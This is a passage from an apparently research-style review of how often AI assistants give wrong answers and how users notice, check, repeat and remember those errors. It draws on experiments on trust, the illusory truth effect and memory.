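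The same results imply that after a wrong answer from Opus 5.5, a second try would have been right about 17% of the time. After a right answer, it would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. Asking twice would therefore expose a minority of this model's errors. But right answers recurred more reliably than wrong ones, and repetition can raise the false share of a person's beliefs only if wrong answers recur more reliably. These results are only a hint about everyday questions, because satellite images are very different from museum dates and a model that fails three times may give three different wrong answers.

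### How a small rate becomes frequent exposure

If 2% of answers are wrong, a person who reads ten a day gets a wrong one every five days on average, or 73 a year. The chance of getting at least one in a given week is 76%.

| Error rate per answer | Wrong answers a year, at one answer a day | Wrong answers a year, at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 37 |
| 2% | 7 | 73 |
| 5% | 18 | 183 |
| 9% | 33 | 329 |

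The left-hand column is closer to the average ChatGPT user, who sent fewer than four messages a day in mid-2025 and mostly wasn't looking for information. The right-hand column describes a fairly small group of heavy users. The totals also count repeats of the same error separately. If someone asks about the same medicine every month and gets the same wrong dose each time, that counts as twelve errors over a year.

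### Whether errors are getting rarer or subtler

On most repeated tests, errors have become rarer. Oumi found that Google's error rate fell from 15% to 9% in four months, and States United recorded a fall to zero. But The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a NewsGuard test in which chatbots repeated false claims on 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking also did worse than GPT-5 Thinking, before GPT-5.2 improved on both. The decline in errors over two years seems clear enough for short factual questions, but less clear for breaking news.

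There is less evidence that errors are becoming subtler. Google's right answers became harder to verify, and its wrong ones would also be harder to spot if their links are no better. After the error rate in States United's tests had fallen to zero, ChatGPT still gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop. A voter who thinks such a list is complete will hold a false belief, even though the list itself isn't false. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

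If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining errors will be harder to spot on average, even if no new subtle ones appear. Readers could still miss fewer errors in total, as in the earlier example where the error rate falls from 9% to 3%.

To tell whether this is happening, researchers would need to sample questions from real conversations, ask every new version of an assistant those same questions, and have people grade the answers by the same rules each time. Questions whose answers change, such as who holds an office, would need an updated answer key. The researchers would then show the wrong answers, mixed with right ones, to people who don't know the subject and ask which look wrong. The number of missed errors per thousand answers would matter more than the error rate or the average subtlety of the errors. AI companies already have the conversations, but they don't publish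 figures that separate missed errors from noticed ones.

### What the rates imply for the three views

Low error rates per claim are a problem for the view that errors build up. Suppose someone reads ten answers a day, with about 75 claims in total. In the stock-and-flow model, GPT-4o's error rate of 12.9% would eventually leave them with about 107 false beliefs, or 11% of what they had learned from it. At GPT-5.2 Thinking's reported 0.8%, they would have about 7, or 0.7%. Seven false beliefs could still do harm if one concerns a dose, or if the person bases other beliefs on them. But because they would pick up so few false beliefs from the assistant, drift would reach a worrying level only if false beliefs spread or outlasted true ones.

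Falling error rates strengthen the case that users end up better informed. In the earlier comparison, the old source was wrong 20% of the time and the user noticed 15% of the assistant's errors. That user ended up worse informed after switching only if they had caught more than 62% of the old source's errors. If the assistant's error rate is 2%, that threshold rises to about 91%, and few people check so well. At the 13.9% error rate that IFPG found for voting logistics, it falls to 41%. A voter who used to read the state's election website, which should seldom be wrong, ends up worse informed after switching at either rate.

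An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed, which people who worry about shared errors need to know. A rate of 2% could mean that an assistant gets every question wrong one time in fifty, or that it always gets one question in fifty wrong. If a million people ask about the Marley museum, the first kind of assistant misleads 20,000 of them, and most of their friends can correct them, while the second misleads either all of them or none. *EarthRecord*'s results suggest that the best models are closer to the second kind on hard questions, while the results from Humanity's First Exam look more like the first. Repeating the same questions daily, as Full Fact has begun to do, could show which kind of error is more common for everyday facts, but it would take far more than 22 questions.

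## Whether users notice errors and learn how far to trust

A wrong answer leaves no false belief if the user spots it at once. In the stock-and-flow model, c, the share of errors that a person notices, is set at 0.15. But catching an error takes several steps. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of how people handle chatbots' wrong answers and distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. They add that a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

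Suppose a user doubts 40% of the wrong answers they read, checks half of those, and finds the error in three out of four checks. They catch 15% of the errors (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75). Another user might also catch 15% by doubting nearly everything but checking badly. Researchers mostly measure reliance, so they can seldom tell these two users apart. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues compare, only six examined checking and two examined doubt.

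### Planted errors in a statistics course

The 15% figure comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and other adults worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

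Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. If the few who caught an error did as well as the learners with the error-free chatbot, the rest would have got only about 21% right. The gap was this large partly because each error concerned the topic the learner was practising, whereas few people have to use a museum date. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors they saw.

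Many learners checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often, while those with little chatbot experience reported them less often. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds that learners have too much to take in and put short-term gains first.

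It is hard to say whether everyday users would notice more or fewer than 15% of errors. They may notice fewer because nobody pays them to look and no button under each answer reminds them that it may be wrong. A general warning probably doesn't help enough to offset this. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. On the other hand, everyday users sometimes ask about subjects they know well, while the learners were new to theirs.

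### Who checks, and what they open

The learners in the statistics course could have looked the answers up, and Yazan and colleagues recorded how often people do so. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions of a kind that chatbots tend to get wrong, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. (The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants is better known.) A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could consult any source. A button opened Google, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

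Most people checked the chatbot's answers either every time or never. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less, and people were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. One participant said they "kind of blindly" trusted ChatGPT because they used it throughout the day.

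If everyday users divide in the same way, the average rate at which they notice errors describes almost none of them. An average of 15% could mean that most people catch almost no errors and a few catch many. Drift would then be concentrated in the people who never check, and a study that reported only averages would understate it for them.

But the people who checked didn't do noticeably better. The number of ordinary web pages participants opened was unrelated to their accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is partly because the researchers had picked questions on which sources disagree. For example, the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but participants could find a Wikipedia page that ranked Venezuela higher. Participants also described looking for agreement between sources, and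 because they saw the chatbot's answer first, a single page that matched it could be enough to convince them.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Consulting the tools may not have been why, because each person did no better on questions where they used more tools than usual.

The chatbot supplied links with its answers, but pages from those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants opened. This figure doesn't measure how often people clicked a link when they saw one, and the Google button offered an easy alternative. Still, many participants checked diligently, by starting a new search. If users of Google's AI Overviews behave the same way, few will discover that the linked pages often fail to support the answer.

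Half of the participants used a chatbot that gave the same facts as the neutral one but in a warmer style, opening with "Amazing question!", using emojis and offering to explore the topic further. When the warm chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high as with the neutral chatbot. Doubling the odds would raise agreement from 50% to 67%. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.03), and the warm style had no significant effect on accuracy. If the effect is real, people may not be aware of it, since only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided whether to trust it.

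These figures may overstate how much people check. Many people abandoned the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. But some may have looked things up in another browser, which the extension didn't record.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

People can also avoid errors by declining to answer a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that few people write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Only some participants had access to the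 AI, but all could decline to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Without AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
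| 4: AI answer shown without a request | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The fall from 44% to 3% is the largest of these, but the pattern is the same throughout. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, and the share of wrong ones rose from a little over 40% to nearly 90%. Some people must therefore have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached. People were also more confident with the AI, averaging 76 out of 100 in the second experiment, compared with 30 without it.

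Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones helped a little. In three of the experiments, the researchers offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". In experiment 2, people under this scheme who had the AI answered 17% of questions correctly and 2% with "I don't know", so they lost an average of 6.4 cents a question. Those without the AI lost 1.3 cents. Both groups would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. With money at stake, people asked the AI for help on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right.

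The accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions to make the AI fail. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as completely when the advice is usually right. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, accepting its answer is often sensible, though less so for a dose of medicine than for a detail in a film. Still, the experiments suggest that being unsure does little to stop people from accepting wrong answers.

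### Learning from an assistant's record

Someone who misses most individual errors might still learn, over many conversations, that an assistant is unreliable. Jones and colleagues tested this most fully, in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again.

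The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last) told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, which was used to measure how much its record had affected their trust. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation. This feedback was immediate, unambiguous and came from an authority.

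The table gives the share of participants who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback | 90% | 55% | – |

When participants got feedback, they trusted the advisor more or less depending on how often it had been right. Without feedback, they found an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In experiment 3, the advisor that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive (48% against 38%), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

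The percentages in experiment 3 are lower because the researchers made persuasion harder. In experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In experiment 3, it was the correctly answered question the participant was most confident about, with confidence averaging 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, more than two in five participants gave up their correct answer, like the tourist who correctly remembers that the Marley museum opened in 1986 but accepts 1987.

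Other participants in experiment 3 saw only a one-line message with the supposedly correct answer, instead of talking with an AI instructed to win the argument. Without feedback, 19% adopted the wrong answer if the earlier messages had been right, and 16% did if the earlier messages had been wrong. Everyday AI answers usually include some explanation but don't press the user to change their mind, so their effect is probably somewhere between that of the one-line message and that of the conversation.

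Trust was high from the first conversation and had little room to rise, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the advisor proved itself. In experiment 4, participants adopted the AI's answer in 83% of first conversations where the two disagreed, compared with 50% when the advisor was another participant. A record of being right made little difference to how persuasive the human advisors were. These participants seem to have trusted the AI from the start, whereas the view that errors build up assumes that an assistant first earns trust through right answers. A sharp rise in misplaced trust over months is therefore less likely, but only because so much of it is there at the start.

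Across the four experiments, someone who was 90% confident in their answer was about 17 percentage points harder to persuade of a false claim than of a true one, but at 50% confidence the difference was only about one point. This resistance offers limited protection, because people mostly ask assistants about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

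Resisting one false claim didn't make people more careful with the next. Without feedback, participants rejected many of the always-wrong advisor's early claims but then, in the last conversation, trusted it as much as anyone else did. In experiment 2, they rated the always-right advisor as making fewer mistakes than the others, yet followed all of them equally. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. If so, c can rise for a single answer while the user's trust in the assistant stays the same.

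All this happened in one session, and participants were not paid for accuracy. In the first three experiments, they were undergraduates at a single US university. No popular assistant is wrong every time, so feedback in ordinary life would also reflect a much smaller difference in accuracy than the one between 0% and 100%.

### Which everyday questions supply feedback

Jones and colleagues suggest that people rarely get feedback as good as the feedback in their study. In ordinary life, feedback may come late, as with dietary or financial advice, or reflect many causes besides the AI's help, as with a job application. On historical and political questions, it may never come.

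| Question | When the user could find out | How clearly the result reveals an error |
|---|---|---|
| How to turn off a dashboard warning light | Within minutes | Clearly |
| Whether a shop is open | On arrival | Clearly, but only if the answer was yes |
| How to word a job application | After weeks | Hardly at all, because employers turn people down for many reasons |
| How far apart to plant a hedge | After about three years | Hardly at all, because soil and weather matter too |
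| How long cooked rice keeps | Usually never | Misleadingly, because bad advice seldom makes anyone ill |
| When a museum opened | Usually never | There is no result to judge by |

Users are less likely to discover errors that stop them from doing something than errors that prompt them to act. If the assistant wrongly says the shop is open, the user finds out at the locked door, but if it wrongly says the shop is closed, the user goes elsewhere and never finds out.

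Feedback that an answer is right can also leave false details in the argument for it uncorrected. In experiment 4, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of the conversations in which it argued for the right answer, usually by including an incorrect detail in an otherwise sound argument. About half of the conversations with false statements were about the billiard ball. GPT-5 said, for example, that Mount Everest would be 0.15 millimetres tall on an Earth of that size, when the real figure is about 0.04. Participants then learned that the answer was correct, which, if anything, would have made the wrong height more believable. This is close to a natural low-salience error, since nobody had asked the model to make it.

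Even with clear feedback, people take a long time to discover a low error rate. If an assistant is wrong 9% of the time, a person needs to see 32 answers tested to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If one answer in ten is tested, that means asking 320 questions. Someone who asks 20 a day would need just over two weeks. The average ChatGPT user in mid-2025, who asked for information roughly once a day, would need most of a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

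What people learn about an assistant's accuracy on some subjects may not hold for others. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 2% of questions about car controls and phone settings, where users quickly discover errors, and on 15% of questions about local history, where they don't. A user who judges it by the errors they notice will conclude that it is almost always right, and so may trust it on local history too.

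People's trust in an AI also depends on more than how often they see it make mistakes. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each reviewed 14 images that an AI had supposedly sorted into harmful and harmless. Most participants saw one mistake, and a control group saw none. Among those who saw a mistake, trust depended on how serious it was and whether it came at the beginning, middle or end, even though the AI's accuracy was the same in each case.

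Even calibrated trust in the assistant as a whole would not prevent many false beliefs. Someone who knows that 9% of answers are wrong, but not which ones, will usually do best to accept each answer unless checking is easy. Knowing where errors are most common is much more useful. Suppose a person asks 100 questions, 75 on subjects where the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and 25 on subjects where it is wrong 30% of the time. They can expect nine wrong answers, 7.5 of them on the less reliable subjects. If they check all 25 answers on those subjects and every check succeeds, they will catch 83% of the errors. Checking 25 answers at random would catch only 25%. The participants tracked by Yazan and colleagues were closer to checking at random, because they were no more likely to check an answer when it was wrong.

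### Judging without the assistant after a month

Even well-placed trust can do harm if people who rely on a good assistant get worse at spotting falsehoods themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The chatbot argued for the correct verdict, and the researchers had already removed the six of 55 items that it got wrong.

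Discussing an item with the chatbot raised people's accuracy on it by an average of 21 percentage points. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right kept their view in 99%. But their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, while people recognised real news as well as before.

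The items people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot that day, better measure lasting skill. Accuracy on those items fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, a change that was not statistically significant. The interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is consistent with either a serious loss of skill or no loss. There was no sign that a month of conversations with an accurate chatbot taught people to spot fakes, although more than a quarter of participants came to believe the chatbot had helped them learn.

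Rani and colleagues think that the larger decline may partly reflect fatigue or a short-lived dependence that wears off between sessions. Tiredness could explain why people did badly at the end of a long session, but they were presumably tired in the first session too, so it would explain a decline over the weeks only if they grew more tired or bored each time. That is possible, since the sessions lasted about 40 minutes and the final test in the later ones included two extra items that participants had seen before. The study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of repeating a tedious task.

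The study was also small. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a fall of 15.3 points is about 0.6 of an item per person. Of the 105 people who began, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks.

The researchers also counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense" in participants' messages, and found that agreement with the chatbot rose over the month, from 21% in the first session to 28.5% in the last. Agreeing more often was reasonable because the chatbot was nearly always right. The study can't show whether the same people would have kept agreeing if the chatbot had started to make mistakes.

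## Whether repetition makes errors feel true

Research on the illusory truth effect suggests that someone who misses an error the first time is unlikely to catch it if the claim comes up again, because people usually find a claim more convincing the second time they see it.

### The standard experiment

Hasher and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1977. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes how college students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came back in later sessions and others appeared only once. They were plausible but obscure, such as the true claim that lithium is the lightest metal and the false claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. The students rated the repeated statements as truer with each session, and the ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

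Most researchers now use a version with an exposure phase, a delay and a test. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, ran theirs as follows:

1. Participants read 64 trivia statements, half of them false, and sorted each into a topic such as geography or sport. Nobody asked them whether the statements were true.
2. They took the first test straight away, and others after a day, a week and a month.
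3. In each test, they rated 16 of the old statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

The effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Each statement was old for some participants and new for others, so differences in plausibility between statements can't explain the gap. The researchers also chose statements that British people had been unsure about in an earlier test, such as the false claim that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years.

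One weakness of this method is that repetition can also make people like something more or think it more important. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that most studies ask only about truth, so they can't show whether repetition affects belief specifically or makes people more favourable in general.

### Why a repeated claim seems truer

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which people also judged statements truer when the font was easy to read or the speech easy to understand.

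Referential theory puts more weight on how memory stores the claim. Reading that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 activates what a person associates with Marley, museums and the 1980s, and links these ideas. Reading it again strengthens the links, so the claim seems more coherent. The two explanations are compatible, since stronger links would also make the sentence easier to process. Zhou and Ding (2025) report in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* that the effect extends to statements people never read but could infer from ones they did.

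Relying on repetition to judge what is true is often sensible. In *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) note that a fact has one true version and many false ones, so people usually see the true version more often than any particular false one. They add that this can fail where an algorithm keeps showing people the same kind of material.

### How large the effect is

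The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues drew on 366 results from 31,184 participants. Small studies that found little or no effect were rarer than expected, which suggests that some were never published. The average effect after correction for this was 0.37 standard deviations (interval 0.30 to 0.44), though the correction is less reliable when results vary as widely as these did.

Much depends on what happens when people first see a claim:

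| Condition | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People judged whether the claim was true | 0.10 |
| They did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 |
| They simply read or heard it | 0.47 |
| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 |
| Nothing indicated whether it was true | 0.43 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 |
| They rated it again with no delay | 0.46 |
| They rated it again after more than a week | 0.25 |
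| It came back in the same words | 0.36 |
| It came back in different words | 0.63 |

The negative figure means people rated a repeated claim as less true than a new one. The results for judging truth and for signs of falsehood are fairly solid, but the differences for delay and wording could be due to chance or other differences between the studies. Only 16 of the 366 results involved different wording.

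General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition in the pooled data. However, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites evidence that the effect is much larger when researchers don't tell participants how many statements are false.

An effect of 0.37 standard deviations would be about half a point on a 7-point scale if ratings vary as much as they did for new statements in the data from Henderson and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 1.35 points. In 17 earlier studies with 6- or 7-point scales, they found an average gap of 0.45 points.

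In their own experiment, the 567 people analyzed gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank steadily with time. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many more statements per hundred would get a rating of 5 or higher because people had seen them before. It assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Time since first reading | Repeated | New | Gap | Extra statements per 100 rated 5 or higher |
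|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 19 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 11 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 8 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 4 |

Henderson and colleagues found that the gap shrank over time. Some psychologists had expected it to grow, because people who forget where they read a claim but still find it familiar might credit it to a better source. Forgetting the source therefore doesn't seem to strengthen the effect, at least within a month.

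Most people showed the effect, but to different extents. Over the whole experiment, 85% rated repeated statements higher on average, though only 61% did in the final test. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) collected 108,600 truth judgments from two groups, each tested in five sessions over 33 days. They found that repetition swayed some people substantially more than others, and that these differences were stable. Researchers disagree about what makes someone susceptible, and Zajdler and Schnuerch blame much of the disagreement on unreliable measurement.

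### When a claim comes back many times

Most studies repeat a statement only once or twice. Hassan and Barber used many more repetitions in two experiments, with 51 and 57 people. In the second, participants saw each trivia statement 1, 9, 18 or 27 times in a session of about an hour, and rated how interesting it was each time. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

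New statements averaged 3.64, statements participants had seen once averaged 4.26, and statements they had seen 27 times averaged 4.87. The first exposure therefore added 0.62 points, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61). After nine exposures, any further gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

If everyday errors behave like this, whether an error is repeated at all matters far more than how many times. But Hassan and Barber showed all the repetitions in one session, whereas people would often encounter an assistant's errors days apart. They mention preliminary results from their laboratory suggesting that spaced repetitions have more effect. They also used only true statements, so that nobody would leave the experiment with false beliefs, and relied on earlier evidence that repetition makes false statements seem truer by the same amount.

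### Claims that people have reason to doubt

Knowing the right answer doesn't reliably protect people from believing repeated errors. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* tested participants' knowledge after the experiment and found that repetition had raised belief even in claims they knew enough to reject. The paper calls this "knowledge neglect", meaning that people have the right answer in memory but sometimes go by how easily a sentence reads.

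Strong opinions don't prevent the effect either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) had people who accepted climate science read claims about climate change, then rate the truth of repeated and new claims 15 minutes later. In the larger of two experiments, with 110 such people, claims typical of climate sceptics averaged about 3.0 on a 6-point scale when new and 3.65 when repeated, so one earlier reading moved the average from the false side of the midpoint to the true side. But the delay was short, and the experiment by Henderson and colleagues suggests the effect would have been much smaller a month later.

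Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably increased belief in extremely implausible statements. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* suggests that an earlier study may have found a smaller effect for conspiracy theories only because participants thought them less plausible. This limit offers little protection against errors that are easy to miss, because a wrong museum date or hedge spacing is usually plausible.

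### Different words and different sources

An assistant seldom repeats a sentence word for word, but this probably doesn't matter much. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio tested 718 people with real headlines. On a 6-point truth scale, new headlines averaged 3.64, headlines that participants had seen three times averaged 3.84, and headlines they had seen in three other versions averaged 3.81.

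In another of their experiments, participants saw each headline three times, beside a photograph of either the same person each time or a different person each time. The average rating was nearly the same, at 3.81 with one person and 3.79 with three. Participants were also poor at remembering the number of sources. When one person had shared a headline three times, they estimated on average that nearly two people had.

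Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, directly tested the effect of AI-written repetition. They took posts from two disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. They showed 1,200 Americans either repeated copies of a post, the reworded versions or unrelated posts. The reworded posts did not significantly raise belief in the claim (an estimated increase of 0.13 on a 6-point scale, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.29), but they did make people think that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's broader message.

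In an unplanned analysis, the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans, who had found the claims more believable to begin with, than among Democrats. The study's design may explain the weak overall result as much as the rewording does. Participants started out doubtful, and they didn't rate old and new claims side by side, which tends to make the effect harder to detect.

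Repetition may also make people trust whoever repeats a claim. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2025), in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, paired 40 people with 40 statements, half of which participants saw repeatedly. Participants rated the people paired with the repeated statements as more credible. In a second experiment, they also found new statements from those people more believable. The effect did not appear in a third experiment, which left out the initial truth ratings, but it did appear in a larger experiment with 435 participants, with or without those ratings.

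If this applies to AI, a repeated error could make users trust an assistant's next answer a little more. But repeated truths would do the same, and the people Jones and colleagues studied trusted an AI heavily from the start. Mattavelli and colleagues also compared many sources in their experiments, whereas many people rely on one assistant for everything.

### Whether the effect carries over to assistants

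Repetition can make an error seem truer only if a person encounters the error again. Most people who ask when the Marley museum opened will never ask again, and those who do may get a different date, since assistants often vary their answers. Ye and colleagues left out studies in which the second statement contradicted the first, so their estimate doesn't cover an assistant that answers 1987 one week and 1986 the next. They cite an argument, based on referential theory, that repeating a claim makes it seem truer only if its meaning stays the same. If that is right, neither date would seem much truer.

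The same claim is more likely to come up again within one conversation. For example, the assistant may repeat the gardener's 90-centimetre spacing when it works out how many plants to buy. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, people rated the truth of statements a week after seeing them. Statements seen once averaged 4.27, and those seen three times averaged 4.51. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives some idea of what a few extra mentions might do.

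Participants in these experiments also started out unsure, with average ratings near the middle of the scale. People who use AI assistants often believe an answer when they first read it, so repetition can add less to their belief. Repetition could matter more for details the user didn't ask about, such as a wrong opening date in a long answer about visiting Kingston. In the stock-and-flow model, a user misses 46 errors in 30 days. If the user saw each of them again a month after first reading it, and was as unsure as the participants, repetition would lead the user to rate about two more of the errors as probably true.

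Users who ask an assistant whether a claim is true may have some protection, because judging truth at the first encounter cut the effect to 0.10. This protection seems to wear off after about two days, according to research that Ye and colleagues cite. It also doesn't apply to everyone who asks a question. Someone who asks when a museum opened wants a date to use, and may not consider whether the answer is right. This may be closer to the studies in which something indicated that a claim was true, where the average effect was 0.70. Even a user who asks whether a rumour is true receives such an indication if the assistant wrongly confirms it.

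Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of repetition on true statements and on false ones. A mostly accurate assistant repeats far more truths than errors. They also found no sign that the effect depends on how many of the statements in a study are true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* found that it does, and its direct experiment is better evidence on this point than Ye and colleagues' comparison across studies.

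In a rough calculation, repetition only slightly changes the share of a person's beliefs that are false, whether errors or truths are repeated more often. The calculation assumes that a claim is one and a half times as likely to stick if it is repeated, and that 30% of true claims are. If 30% of unnoticed errors are also repeated, the share stays at 7.8%, as in the original model. If 60% are repeated, it rises to 8.7%. If only 10% are, because the assistant's mistakes vary from one answer to the next, it falls to 7.1%.

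The effect could be much larger for a particular belief. Common misconceptions are the most likely case, because the false version may be more widespread than the true one. Zajdler and Schnuerch's example is the myth that the Eskaleut languages have a hundred words for snow. Assistants may well correct a myth this famous, but they are less likely to correct an obscure one that is common in their training text but rarely debunked. A user might then read it in a chatbot's answer, see it again in Google's AI Overview and hear it from a friend who had asked a different assistant. Pillai and Fazio's results suggest that three sources would be no more persuasive than one source repeating itself three times. But with several sources, the user is more likely to meet the claim a second time, which is when repetition has its largest effect.

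## Whether wrong details are taken into memory

Most people who read a wrong museum date will read it only once, so any lasting harm depends on what they remember from one reading. The stock-and-flow model uses a guess that one claim in ten is remembered. Psychologists have tested something similar by planting false details in stories, films, interviews and, more recently, chatbot conversations, then counting how many people repeat them.

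### How a detail loses its source

Readers can encode a wrong detail, which is the first step in remembering it, even when they know better. *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a reader who reads that Louisville is the capital of Kentucky. The reader forms a new link between Louisville and the capital, while the older link to Frankfort, the real capital, may not become active enough to compete. If someone later asks for the capital of Kentucky, the question may cue the reader to recall Louisville.

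A tourist who has taken in a wrong museum date may at first remember reading it in an AI Overview. *Fact learning* (2008) examined how such memories change over time. Participants read stories containing true and misleading information, then took general-knowledge tests immediately and two days later. For each answer, they said whether they remembered learning it, just knew it or only found it familiar. Over the two days, answers that came from the stories shifted from "remembered" to "just known", though repeated testing slowed the shift. The pattern was similar for true and false information, but the shift was larger for true information.

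Someone who remembers a date but not its source has to work out where it came from, and may wrongly credit a guidebook or a museum sign. People make such mistakes about AI too. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports a study in which participants produced half of a set of ideas with a chatbot and half without. About six days later, they misremembered which ideas they had created with AI. The ideas weren't true or false, but people would have to make the same judgement about where a claim came from to discount what an unreliable assistant had told them.

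### False facts in stories

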